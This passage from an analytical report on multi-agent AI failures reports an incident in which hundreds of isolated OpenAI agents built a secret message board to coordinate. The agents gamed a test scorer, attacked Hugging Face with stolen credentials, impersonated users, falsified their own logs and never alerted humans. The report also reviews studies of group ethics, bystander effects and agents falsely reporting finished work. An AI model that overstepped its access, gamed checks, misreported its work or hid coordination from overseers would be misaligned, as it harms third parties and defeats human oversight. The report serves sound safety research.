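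For such actions, the software can ask Chris to confirm. The timing matters, as the experiment by Mao and colleagues shows. When all four subagents had answered and evidence against one of them arrived, the risk still spread in 13.4% of tasks if the orchestrator corrected itself before the first action, and in 56.5% if it did so afterwards. Once a dangerous action was complete, the agents undid the harm in only 3.9% of cases.

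Chris also needs to see what he is approving. If Ash writes the confirmation request, it may ask him to approve a routine backup, because that is what Ash believes it is making. The software should instead show him the outside address and the list of emails, taken directly from the action Jarvis is about to carry out.

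## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been working in isolation found a way to write to one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had asked the agents to communicate or to attack the company. Most of the messages and much of the agents' reasoning survive, so the incident can be checked for each of the four failures.

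On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the attack, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The two accounts are not independent of each other, because the outside investigators worked with data from OpenAI and OpenAI drew on their findings. Where the accounts agree, they often rely on the same records.

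### The test and the models

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to use a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called the flag. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure what the models could do. From 7 July, it launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days.

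Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI had trained the research model for persistence and for collaboration between agents, among other things, and did not intend to release it.

Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. If both figures are right, models solved some tasks without using the intended flaw. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among those 198, so a task that no model had ever solved was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had.

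### How the board returned

OpenAI's agents had built a message board before. On 12 May, during training, an agent that lacked a file left a note in Artifactory, the repository from which agents installed software, asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity around 26 May. On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an improvised board, but they saw no need to stop the run.

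In early July, the agents' traffic brought Artifactory down. OpenAI replaced it with a fresh copy on 6 July, which erased all the messages, and resumed its hacking tests the next day. By the afternoon of 8 July, agents were writing to each other again. Anderson writes that OpenAI had cleared the first board without detecting it. But OpenAI says that some staff had seen the board, and that the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that it existed or what it meant.

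Nothing on the first board survived, so the agents did not learn to build the second by reading it. The agent that started the main board, at about 23:00 UTC on 8 July, did not know that others had opened a smaller one a few hours earlier. It had concluded that its task was impossible, noticed other agents using the same repository, and posted a request for ideas. OpenAI says that the research model had trained while agents had the first board, and that its training had sometimes rewarded improvised messaging. The model was still prone to starting a new board after the first was cleared.

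### How the agents divided the work

Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The next morning PHASEONE[big] (OpenAI redacted part of the name) joined, with the same task as the board's founder, PHASEONE10841, but a much larger budget. The founder handed over its notes, and PHASEONE[big] then began assigning work to other agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. The recipients often passed on parts of the work, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big].

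Most of this work served a plan to cheat. Within hours, the agents had learned how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they believed an automated scorer would also check the record of each run and reject any flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had. Instead, hundreds of them worked for days on ways to deceive the scorer they expected.

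Some of their experiments were likely to ruin the task of any agent that ran them, so coordinators recruited agents that had little budget left. One agreed, then tried to put the experiment off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise because the result could "save hundreds", and the first agent appears to have gone ahead.

The agents targeted Hugging Face to search its private datasets for useful records of earlier tests. On 10 July, an agent called 38148c found working login credentials of Hugging Face users and posted them on the board. Early on 11 July, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose private files. That afternoon another agent, JAN183411, ran its own commands on the company's machines. Agents took on separate parts of the attack, which they called lanes, and a few acted as coordinators. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's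 production workers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process stopped them, but do not know which. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect the intrusion to its own agents until 20 July, after an alert about a different set of agents.

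### Which methods and goals spread

Agents on the board changed their behaviour after others posted new methods. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started. About 20% were taking part in work on Hugging Face when 38148c showed that it could read the company's files. The share then climbed quickly to over 90%, although some agents may have joined only briefly. Another agent had repeated the technique and posted its version. In the spread model, a post on a board that everybody reads has a very large *k*.

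Agents running on different models also shared information. One running on GPT-5.6 Sol took a Hugging Face credential from the board and used it to read protected data.

A method spread best when its inventor made it easy to use. Several agents apparently discovered how to falsify entries in their own records before the agent whose technique spread, though the order is uncertain because Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct the times. The later agent posted ready-made code with instructions. One of the earlier agents crashed within seconds, and the others do not seem to have posted anything similar. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts.

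Some shared habits arose independently. On 9 July, one agent created a personal mailbox on the board, which nobody used. About five hours later, a second agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. Copying began later, when an agent inspected another's mailbox and decided to copy it. Counting mailboxes alone would therefore overestimate how much the agents learned from each other.

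It is harder to tell whether the agents adopted new goals. Many wanted to cheat before they found the board, and attacking Hugging Face was a new way to do it. Wijk and colleagues took 100 agents that joined at the busiest time and had a language model tag each agent's one or more reasons for joining.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| **Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it** | 97 |
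| **Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts** | 89 |
| **Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials** | 66 |
| **Looking around for anything useful** | 44 |
| **An assignment or division of labour** | 25 |
| **Resetting the target software** | 25 |
| **Helping other agents or the group** | 21 |

The two reports give different main motives for the agents. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues classified about 60% as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% as mainly interested in solutions or records. The agents could already produce the flags, which fits this second account better. But Wijk and colleagues had no time to check their classifications carefully, and admit that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

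On either account, most agents joined to advance their own tasks. But some also did things that could only help others, such as leaving information that would reach the board after their own run had ended. Few agents tried to benefit from the board without contributing to it.

Wijk and colleagues think the group of agents reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have reached, even over a long run. They did not test this, and they can't say how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period studied.

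On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material from the earlier activity still stored in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator access. Reading the material was enough, so they did not need to communicate with the agents that had left it there.

### What "peers doing it" shows

One agent justified continuing the attack this way: "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." It gave two reasons, and the quotation doesn't show which mattered or whether the agent would have stopped without either. This is a single example, and nobody knows how common the reasoning was, because the tags in the table cover agents that wanted to help their peers but not agents that took their peers' conduct as permission.

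The peers' conduct was almost no evidence that the attack was acceptable, because most of them ran on the same model, had similar tasks and had no more authority than the agent making the decision.

Their conduct could have been evidence that the attack was useful, but many agents had no clear idea how it would help. JAN183411 noted that another agent had already searched one set of records and found nothing, but carried on because other records might contain something new.

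Agents also treated the board as an authority. One reasoned that it could explore some credentials because the board had not prohibited it. Another announced a risky step and said it would go ahead unless someone vetoed it. It waited only about 40 seconds, received no reply, and proceeded.

The belief about the scorer was a different kind of error because it had a basis in the ExploitGym paper and didn't arise from the agents agreeing with one another. But PHASEONE10841 passed it to its successor as an established fact. It was also hard to test because an agent stopped running once it submitted its answer, so it couldn't tell the others whether it had passed.

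The agents sometimes corrected each other on questions they could test. Their machines occasionally reset without warning, and an early theory was that the machines lacked memory. The agents dropped it when others reported resets on machines using little memory. PHASEONE[big] had hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the software it had to attack. It seems to have lost interest when the agents it sent to look found no connection, though its transcript ends soon afterwards.

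### Names and signatures

The agents mostly knew which other agent they were dealing with. They posted under names they chose themselves, and Wijk and colleagues found that a name usually belonged to one agent throughout. PHASEONE[big] picked its name to distinguish itself from the agent with the same task. Another agent lost some of its memory in a reset and later came across messages it did not remember sending but, unlike Flux, recognised them as its own.

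However, nothing prevented an agent from using another agent's name. On 13 July, one agent apologised for mixing up two names, posting as another agent and setting off an action by mistake. Others worried that someone might do the same on purpose, so they began to sign important messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages.

Nothing outside the board established who held each key, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without verifying it. A signature could not have authorised the attack anyway, because no agent on the board had the right to permit it.

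The agents impersonated real people to outsiders, using accounts whose credentials they had found. To request access to a dataset, one agent chose the stolen account that looked most established, because that account's owner seemed more likely to get approval.

### Refusals, objections and reports

The agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that recognised another's uploads to Hugging Face as malicious and decided not to take part. A second agent decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using credentials it had no right to.

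A third objection stopped an agent from emailing the owner of a private dataset. The agent had gained access to an email account and asked the board for consent before writing. Another agent, 38148C, vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first agent complied. 38148C objected even though it was apparently the same agent that had published the stolen credentials and first extracted files from Hugging Face's servers.

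Anderson, whose essay appeared on the same day as the two reports, writes that there was no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the swarm. This is consistent with the behavior of the agent that declined, which avoided the attack but did not try to prevent it. One agent did stop another's action with a veto, and a further agent called on the board for urgent containment when it found an exposed key, but neither report describes an agent that tried to end the whole attack.

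The claim about reporting is better supported. Wijk and colleagues searched all of their roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human. They found between three and six, none of which alerted a human or looked for a way to reach one. One thought it was not its task to report exposed credentials. Another noted that there was no user to notify.

The number of agents that refused is unknown. The search for ethical reservations covered only samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, so there may have been more refusals than the one described. The roughly 500 board members that did not attack cannot be assumed to have objected, since many may have stopped running before the attack or been working on something else.

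### Competing explanations

Most of the agents ran on the same model and faced the same kind of test, so they might have behaved alike without influencing each other. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that the training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating or breaking into the systems around them. Both behaviours became more common in training runs that contributed to the model. Unauthorised messages between agents did not become more frequent overall, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

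Training in teamwork may have made the agents too ready to follow each other. OpenAI teaches its models to divide work among subagents through an official collaboration tool, and believes this habit carried over to improvised channels. An agent used to taking orders from an orchestrator might treat a stranger's assignment the same way. One agent that hesitated to sacrifice its own task reasoned, "We should obey collective." However, only 25 of the 100 agents in the table joined partly because of an assignment or a division of labour.

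Anderson raises a third possibility, self-selection. An agent was unlikely to discover the board unless it was already looking for a way around its task, so the agents there may have been unusually easy to persuade. The concentration of impossible tasks supports this, as does OpenAI's finding that agents with more room to reason were more likely to take part in the board. If Anderson is right, the figure of over 90% is weak evidence of how an agent with a solvable task would have reacted.

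These explanations are compatible. Self-selection explains who was on the board, but not why agents that had been there for hours moved to Hugging Face shortly after one of them showed that the company's servers were vulnerable. Shared training could explain that timing only if hundreds of agents had been about to find the same opening on their own, which seems unlikely. The board therefore probably caused most of them to attack Hugging Face when they did. It is much less clear that the board made them more willing to attack anyone at all.

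### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Wijk and colleagues studied transcripts only from agents that used a board, so they had no comparison group. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and some with impossible tasks presumably never found the board. If those agents attacked outside systems about as often as the agents that used it, shared training would be the better explanation for the attacks. If they rarely did, the board could be the cause, but so could whatever led some agents to look for it.

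An experiment could remove that doubt by showing a board to randomly chosen agents in a simulated network. One group would see a working attack method but no sign that anyone was using it, and a second would see that their peers had joined an attack but not how. A rise in attacks in the first group would point to the transfer of a method, and a rise in the second to social reinforcement. Repeating the test with solvable tasks would show how much the impossible ones contributed. Researchers would need otherwise similar models with and without teamwork training to isolate its effect.

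Outsiders could not have run such tests on the research model. OpenAI deactivated it after the incident and told Wijk and colleagues that its own researchers had no access either. OpenAI reports that in preliminary experiments, agents given the instructions and software from its public products were over 100 times less likely to break into other systems during ExploitGym. This suggests the agents' set-up mattered a great deal. But OpenAI does not say whether those agents had a board to read, so the result doesn't distinguish between the explanations.

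### Limits of the investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their first sets of transcripts turned out to cover only about 30% of the relevant activity. The final set covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, but they had it only for the last two days. They could not repeat all of their earlier analyses on it, so some findings rest on the smaller sets.

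OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation, which covered 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The scope excluded how the behaviour originated in training, OpenAI's handling of the incident and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The main evidence on the effects of training, which are central to two of the three explanations, is therefore OpenAI's review of itself.

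OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the outside report. It limited verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning to 30 and withheld some details of how it had trained and used the research model. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they say otherwise, the redactions left out nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free computing for the analysis. They acknowledge that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future and that this influenced some judgement calls in drafting, but they stand by their conclusions.

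The most unusual limitation is that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, did much of the analysis, because many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long and three people could not read them all. The model made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case it did not make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. A second copy of the model suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

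Wijk and colleagues caught that mistake but expect they missed others. They warn that the summaries may make the agents look better intentioned and better organised than they were, and they cannot rule out that the model misled them deliberately. The figures they derived with simple text searches, such as the number of messages, depend less on the model's judgement than the figures for motives, refusals and attempts to warn humans. A team could check the less certain figures with another developer's model if OpenAI shared the same transcripts.

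## Which agent caused the harm, and why none stopped it

About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and none of them alerted a human. If any one of them had dropped out, the attack would almost certainly have continued. These facts illustrate two different problems that people call diffused responsibility. The first is inaction, where everybody who could check or stop something leaves it to somebody else. The second is a failure of attribution, where nobody can identify a particular agent as the cause of the harm.

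Agents can fail to stop a harm even when its cause is easy to trace, and the reverse also happens. Five agents may see that a backup has failed and each assume that another will report it, while the log shows exactly which agent saw what. Or three agents may each edit a file carefully, but the combined edits corrupt it. No agent neglected a duty, yet it is hard to attribute the damage to any one of them. Who is responsible for the harm, legally or otherwise, is a separate question.

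### The bystander effect in people

The idea of diffused responsibility comes from social psychology. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom from separate rooms. One of the participants, whose voice was a recording, then seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who believed they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who believed there was one other listener and 31% of those who believed there were four others. The students could not see how the others reacted, so they were not copying each other. Darley and Latané concluded that responsibility was spread among the listeners, so each student felt less of it.

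Although each listener is much less likely to help when there are more of them, the victim's chance of getting help barely changes if they decide independently. At these rates, the chance that at least one listener helps is 85% with one listener, 1 − 0.38² = 86% with two, and 1 − 0.69⁵ = 84% with five.

Game theory makes a gloomier prediction, that help becomes less likely as the group grows. In the volunteer's dilemma, any one of *n* players can secure a benefit *b* for everybody at a personal cost *c*. In the equilibrium where all players behave alike, each is indifferent between volunteering and waiting, so the probability that the other *n* − 1 players all hold back must be *c*/*b*. The probability that nobody volunteers is then (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)). If *c*/*b* is 0.1, each of two players volunteers 90% of the time, and nobody does in 1% of cases. With ten players, each volunteers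 only 23% of the time, and nobody does in 7.7% of cases. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) reports that experiments confirm that people volunteer less in larger groups, but typically do not show that help becomes less likely overall.

In a group of AI agents, greater numbers may not make up for each agent being less likely to help. Five listeners who each have a 31% chance of helping are nearly as likely to produce help as one listener with an 85% chance, but only because they decide separately. If five copies of one model all make the same choice, the chance that anyone helps is still 31%.

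### Organisations that behave worse than one agent

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with groups that ran on the same model. Ten of the twelve tasks asked for a business proposal and drew on cases in which a US agency had accused a company of wrongdoing. In one, a regional bank wanted higher profits, which the lender Countrywide Financial had pursued through discriminatory lending. The other two tasks involved a news recommender that could gain views by promoting misinformation and software that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

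On Claude Opus 4.1, the groups met the business goals better than single agents did but scored lower on ethics. A language model graded the ethics of the proposals against Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, and the groups scored 2.92 points lower on a scale from 1 to 7. Single agents refused more often, and refusals received a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points when refusals were excluded. Human readers of 74 proposals also scored the groups lower on ethics, giving them 0.38 and the single agents 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1.

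The transcripts suggest several reasons why no agent stopped the harm. A manager agent split the job into narrow parts, and agents that only had to search the web or project revenue did not consider the ethics of the whole job. Agents that objected by email got no answer, and their colleagues then stopped writing to them. In one run of the news task, an agent asked a colleague to approve a strategy that maximised misinformation. The colleague had written a more balanced algorithm itself but approved the strategy without comment. Shen and colleagues suspect that having a reviewer lets each agent assume that ethics is someone else's responsibility.

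A group's low ethics score is not yet evidence of a bystander effect. Only the last suspicion, that agents left the problem to one another, resembles what Darley and Latané found. The score could also be low because agents never saw the ethical problem, or because an agent objected and lost its place in the conversation.

The gap also varies with the model. On Opus 4.5, the drop in ethics score from working in a group shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 on the proposals and from 0.154 to 0.007 on sepsis (both on a scale from 0 to 1), but stayed at 0.142 on the news task. The GPT models that Shen and colleagues tested showed no consistent gap, and GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone. The number of agents also didn't matter much across 90 organisations of 3 to 16 agents. If responsibility diffused as it did over the intercom, we would expect the largest organisations to do clearly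 worse.

### Diffused responsibility or a missing instruction

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, looked for the mechanism in teams of one project manager and eight coders, run on five Claude models. The manager split the work, and the coders could not write to each other. On the sepsis task, the team had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Treating only 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, and discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

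The table shows how many percentage points lower teams scored on safety than single agents. Safety was measured as the share of sepsis cases caught or the share of recommended articles free of misinformation.

| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| **Mythos Preview** | 59 | 3 |
| **Opus 4.7** | 36 | 17 |
| **Opus 4.6** | 35 | 12 |
| **Sonnet 4.6** | 1 | 14 |
| **Opus 4.1** | 5 | 15 |

A gap of 59 points means the team missed about 17 more of the 28 patients with sepsis. The same model had the smallest gap on the news task, so a good result on one task is a poor predictor of the result on another.

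Srinivasan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete system, whether any had noticed a harmful result, and whether any had tried to fix it. Across the five models, single agents beat teams on sepsis by an average of 24 points. Adjusting for those three behaviours reduced the gap to 4 points on sepsis, and from 12 points to 10 on the news task. Failure to check and act could therefore explain most of the gap on sepsis but little of it on news. Even the sepsis result is a correlation, because the researchers did not randomly assign teams to test or not. The annotating model also knew how each run had ended, although it had to support every judgement with a verbatim quotation.

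The coders may still have done nothing wrong by their own standards. A coder told to write one module is following its instructions when it leaves the others alone. Srinivasan and colleagues call this sensible, since an agent that acts outside its assignment can also do harm. A person who hears someone having a seizure has an unwritten duty to help, whereas a coder's duties come largely from its prompt.

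One of their interventions helps separate the two explanations. They told every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any problem it saw, in any module. On sepsis, this did not close the gap. Mutual review did not close it either, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Naming one coder as safety lead, with the power to change any file, worked much better, though the results for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1 were uneven. If the agents had lacked only an instruction, giving it to all eight should have helped at least as much as giving it to one. This is the best evidence so far that each agent leaves checking to the others.

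The evidence isn't conclusive. Eight coders working at the same time may each test the system before the others have finished, while a lead responsible for the integrated system has a reason to return to it at the end. The most reliable remedy also combined the lead with a written safety specification, which seems to work differently. On its own, the specification raised the sepsis score by 15 points but barely changed how often agents tested the system or noticed harm. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made the coders more cautious within their own modules.

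Telling every agent to keep watch can also make the group less productive. In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) had four agents cook soups together in a video game, sometimes with a saboteur among them. In one version the agents had to point out bottlenecks, and in the other they also had to work out who was causing them. In games with no saboteur, agents that also had to look for a culprit made 37.5% fewer soups than those that only pointed out bottlenecks.

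### Tests that vary the number of agents

Hardly any study runs a clean test of the bystander effect, which would give every agent the same information and instruction and change only how many other agents could act.

*The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026) comes closest to testing whether models are less careful when others will catch their mistakes. Shehata and Li gave models puzzles with a wrong suggestion in the prompt, and told each model that up to five others would check its answer and correct any errors. The checkers did not exist. If models were less careful under these conditions, announcing even one checker should have lowered accuracy. In eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, it changed accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. In the ninth, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 98% to 25%.

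The large drops elsewhere, such as GPT-5.4's from 100% to 23% on another dataset, came with two or more checkers. But in those conditions, Shehata and Li also told the model that all the checkers had agreed on the wrong answer. They conclude that the expected consensus caused the drops, rather than the checkers' mere presence. So despite its title, the study mostly measures conformity. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not adopt the wrong answer under any condition.

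*They'll Verify. They Just Won't Act* (2026) reports that a checking agent blocked bad code in 41% of runs when it was the only checker and in 30% when it was part of a chain of checkers, a difference that could easily be chance. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), groups of three to ten agents played the volunteer's dilemma after announcing what they would do. The agents broke their word in 35% to 41% of cases, and larger groups did not do so consistently more or less often. This rate doesn't measure how often at least one agent volunteered.

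Two other group effects are easy to confuse with this one. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) finds that models become more willing to sacrifice one person to benefit many when they discuss a moral dilemma than when they judge it alone, regardless of group size. The discussion changes their judgement, but they are not waiting for one another to act. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) finds that each agent in a debate adds much less as the group grows. Its title comes from an old finding about human teams, but the paper calls the resemblance structural and does not claim that agents loaf. Their answers overlap heavily, so extra agents contribute little even if they try just as hard.

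Language models' training data also includes descriptions of the bystander effect. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), which ran classic psychology experiments on models, found that some effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. A model that recognises the intercom seizure experiment may therefore reproduce its published result. The same project plans a bystander test with several agents in a shared channel but has not yet run it. A useful version would disguise the emergency as ordinary work, such as a failing backup visible to two, four or eight agents.

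### Agents that notice and stay silent

Agents sometimes fail to act for reasons unrelated to how many others are present. Ash saw that Flux had mistaken itself for a twin but did not step in, and nobody knows why. A better-documented case comes from *Avalon-M1* (2026), which tested a model in groups of eight agents at intervals during training on collective rewards. In one scenario, the agents could take control away from a human committee and could also report concerns to an independent inspector-general. No agent took control. After 50 training steps, every group reported at least one concern to the inspector. From step 100 onwards, at most 7% of groups reported anything to the inspector or the committee.

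Something in the training had made reports rarer. The agents had not stopped noticing, since most of them still weighed in their reasoning whether to take control. The groups were also the same size as before, so more bystanders can't explain the fall. An owner who saw only that the later groups stayed silent might well have blamed diffused responsibility.

Agents can identify a saboteur and still fail to recover from the harm it causes. For each kind of saboteur in the cooking game, teammates named the culprit in at least 88% of games. When the saboteur announced helpful actions but did something else, a teammate named it and described the problem in a single message in 61% of games, and the teams tended to recover. When the saboteur kept moving ingredients to inconvenient places, only 31% of games had such a message, and the teams showed no clear recovery. Heo and colleagues conclude that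 naming the saboteur helps only if the message also describes the problem. That is plausible, but the saboteur that moved ingredients was not only harder to describe but also did more damage, which may have made recovery harder.

### When no single agent was decisive

People usually decide whether an act caused a harm by asking whether the harm would have happened without it. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) illustrates this with two factories on a river, where the fish die only if both pollute. If either factory had not polluted, the fish would have lived, so by this test each factory caused their death.

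Now suppose that both factories pollute, and the waste from either one is enough to kill the fish. If one factory had not polluted, the other would still have killed them, so by the usual question neither factory caused the deaths. The same problem arises in groups of agents whenever more of them contribute than the harm requires.

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern solved this problem in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004) with a number between 0 and 1. An agent's degree of responsibility is

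1/(*k* + 1),

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes after which the outcome would depend on that agent alone. If no set of changes achieves this, the degree is 0. Each of the two factories becomes decisive once the other stops polluting, so *k* is 1 and each has degree 1/2.

Suppose three reviewing agents vote on whether to delete a database, and the deletion needs two votes. If all three approve, no reviewer could have prevented it alone, because two approvals would remain. But if one reviewer had voted no, either of the other two could have stopped the deletion by also voting no. So *k* is 1, and each reviewer's degree of responsibility is 1/2. If the vote is actually 2–1, either approver could have stopped the deletion alone, so *k* is 0 and each approver's degree is 1. The reviewer that voted no has degree 0.

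These numbers add up to 1.5 after the unanimous vote and to 2 after the split one, so they are not shares of a whole. The agent that proposed the deletion has degree 1 in both cases, because there would have been no vote without its proposal.

Reviewers do not know the result when they vote, so Chockler and Halpern separately define an agent's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility it should expect, given its beliefs. Suppose a reviewer believes that each of the other two has an independent 90% chance of approving. The probability that both approve is then 81%, and the probability that exactly one does is 18%. The reviewer's degree of blame for approving is 0.81 × 1/2 + 0.18 × 1 = 0.585. This gets closer to 1/2 as the reviewer becomes surer that the others will approve, so believing that the vote would have passed anyway can at most halve its blame.

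Larger harms can leave each agent with less responsibility. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, describe service agents that each pay a customer compensation within their own limits but together exceed the company's cap. If the cap is $100 and every agent pays $40, three payments total $120, and each payment is decisive. With four payments, the total is $160 and each agent's degree of responsibility falls to 1/2. With five, the total is $200 and the degree falls to 1/3. The measure also ignores order, although the third agent to pay broke the cap and could have looked up the first two payments.

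The degree of responsibility depends on what counts as one agent. If the three reviewers are copies of one model with the same prompt, a single change to that prompt might have changed all three votes. If so, whoever wrote the prompt has degree 1, even though the vote was unanimous.

*Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) counts responsibility as diffused if several agents could each have prevented the outcome. The paper proves that two agents can avoid this only with a rule that has one of them decide alone. With more than two, the rule must have the agents elect one, which then decides alone.

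The safety lead's success is consistent with the theorem, but the theorem doesn't predict it. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that the theorem concerns which agents could have prevented a harm, whereas they measured which agents tried. A sole decider is also dangerous if it is faulty or malicious, so the voting procedures in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* make at least two agents responsible for every harmful outcome. A group can't do this and also have a sole decider, but it can give one agent the duty to check and still allow every other agent to block.

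### Finding the faulty agent in a log

Somebody has to read through a log to find the mistake. People agree well on what kind of mistake it was. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) sorts failures into poor system design, misalignment between agents and inadequate verification of the result. Its annotators reached an agreement of 0.88, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

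Identifying the agent that caused a failure is harder, at least for models. The standard benchmark, Who&When, comes from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) by Shaokun Zhang and colleagues. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes the benchmark's core as 184 logs of failed runs, each with a label for the decisive error. In the original tests, the best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for identifying the step where the error occurred was right 14.2%.

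The higher figure overstates how well the methods work. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that a prediction counts as correct for the agent even if it points to the wrong one of that agent's messages. If a coding agent causes half of the failures, a program that always names the coding agent scores 50%. To repair a system, its owner usually needs to know which step caused the failure.

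Newer methods do better. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) replaces the usual language model, which reasons over the whole log, with a much lighter one that scores each step for signs of error. It finds the faulty step more accurately than the methods based on language models and takes 79% less time than the fastest of them. Another approach trains a small model on about 2,500 failed runs. But the first results were so low that a method can lead this benchmark and still miss many of the faulty steps. *DCFA* (2026) adds that methods which rely on a language model's own reasoning get worse on long logs. Some transcripts from the July attack ran to millions of tokens, so these methods may do poorly on them.

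The labels can also leave out agents that contributed to the failure, a usual weakness of tests that ask whether correcting one step would have prevented the harm. The benchmark defines the decisive error as the earliest one whose correction would have prevented the failure. After the 2–1 vote, correcting the proposal or either approval would have saved the database, but only the proposal gets the label because it came first. After the unanimous vote, correcting any single approval would not have changed the outcome, so only the proposal qualifies and none of the three reviewers is labeled.

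Researchers have noticed part of this. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) acknowledges that several steps in one run may meet the definition. *ASCon* (2026) allows a list of faulty agents, each with its own steps and error types, and the list could include all three reviewers.

The cause is also hard to identify because an agent may act differently each time it runs. Correcting a step therefore doesn't settle what would have happened without the error. Suppose a task succeeds in seven of ten runs with the step corrected and in three of ten without the correction. The error made failure more likely, but the original run might have failed anyway. Naming one agent and one step as the cause leaves out this uncertainty.

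### Records that make attribution possible

Ma and colleagues set out what an investigator must show before blaming an interaction between agents. The investigator must use the record to identify the point where the agents' work met, such as a handover or a review. They must then show how that point contributed to the harm and that the result broke one of the organisation's rules, citing the steps that prove it. If the evidence falls short, the case stays undecided. The paper's list of risks includes a "verification vacuum", a check that has no clear owner.

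Working out which agent caused the harm, and why none stopped it, requires more than a chat log. For the overspent compensation, an investigator needs the payments themselves, the policy in force that day, and a record of which agents looked up the earlier payments. It also helps to know what each agent had in its context when it acted. Otherwise nobody can distinguish a reviewer that saw the problem and left it to others from one that never saw it. The log should identify the session as well as the account, because two sessions of one agent can post under the same name. It should also keep any linked document as the agent read it, since the author may have changed the text afterwards.

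False reports by agents undermine all of this. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* often claimed to have finished tasks that they had not. If one agent writes "backup complete" without having made a backup, and a second agent reads this and deletes the original files, a log of messages alone would make the first agent look careful and the second reckless. A log of the commands would show that the first agent never ran the backup. If each report has an independent 10% chance of being false, an investigator who relies on five reports has only a 59% chance that all five are true.

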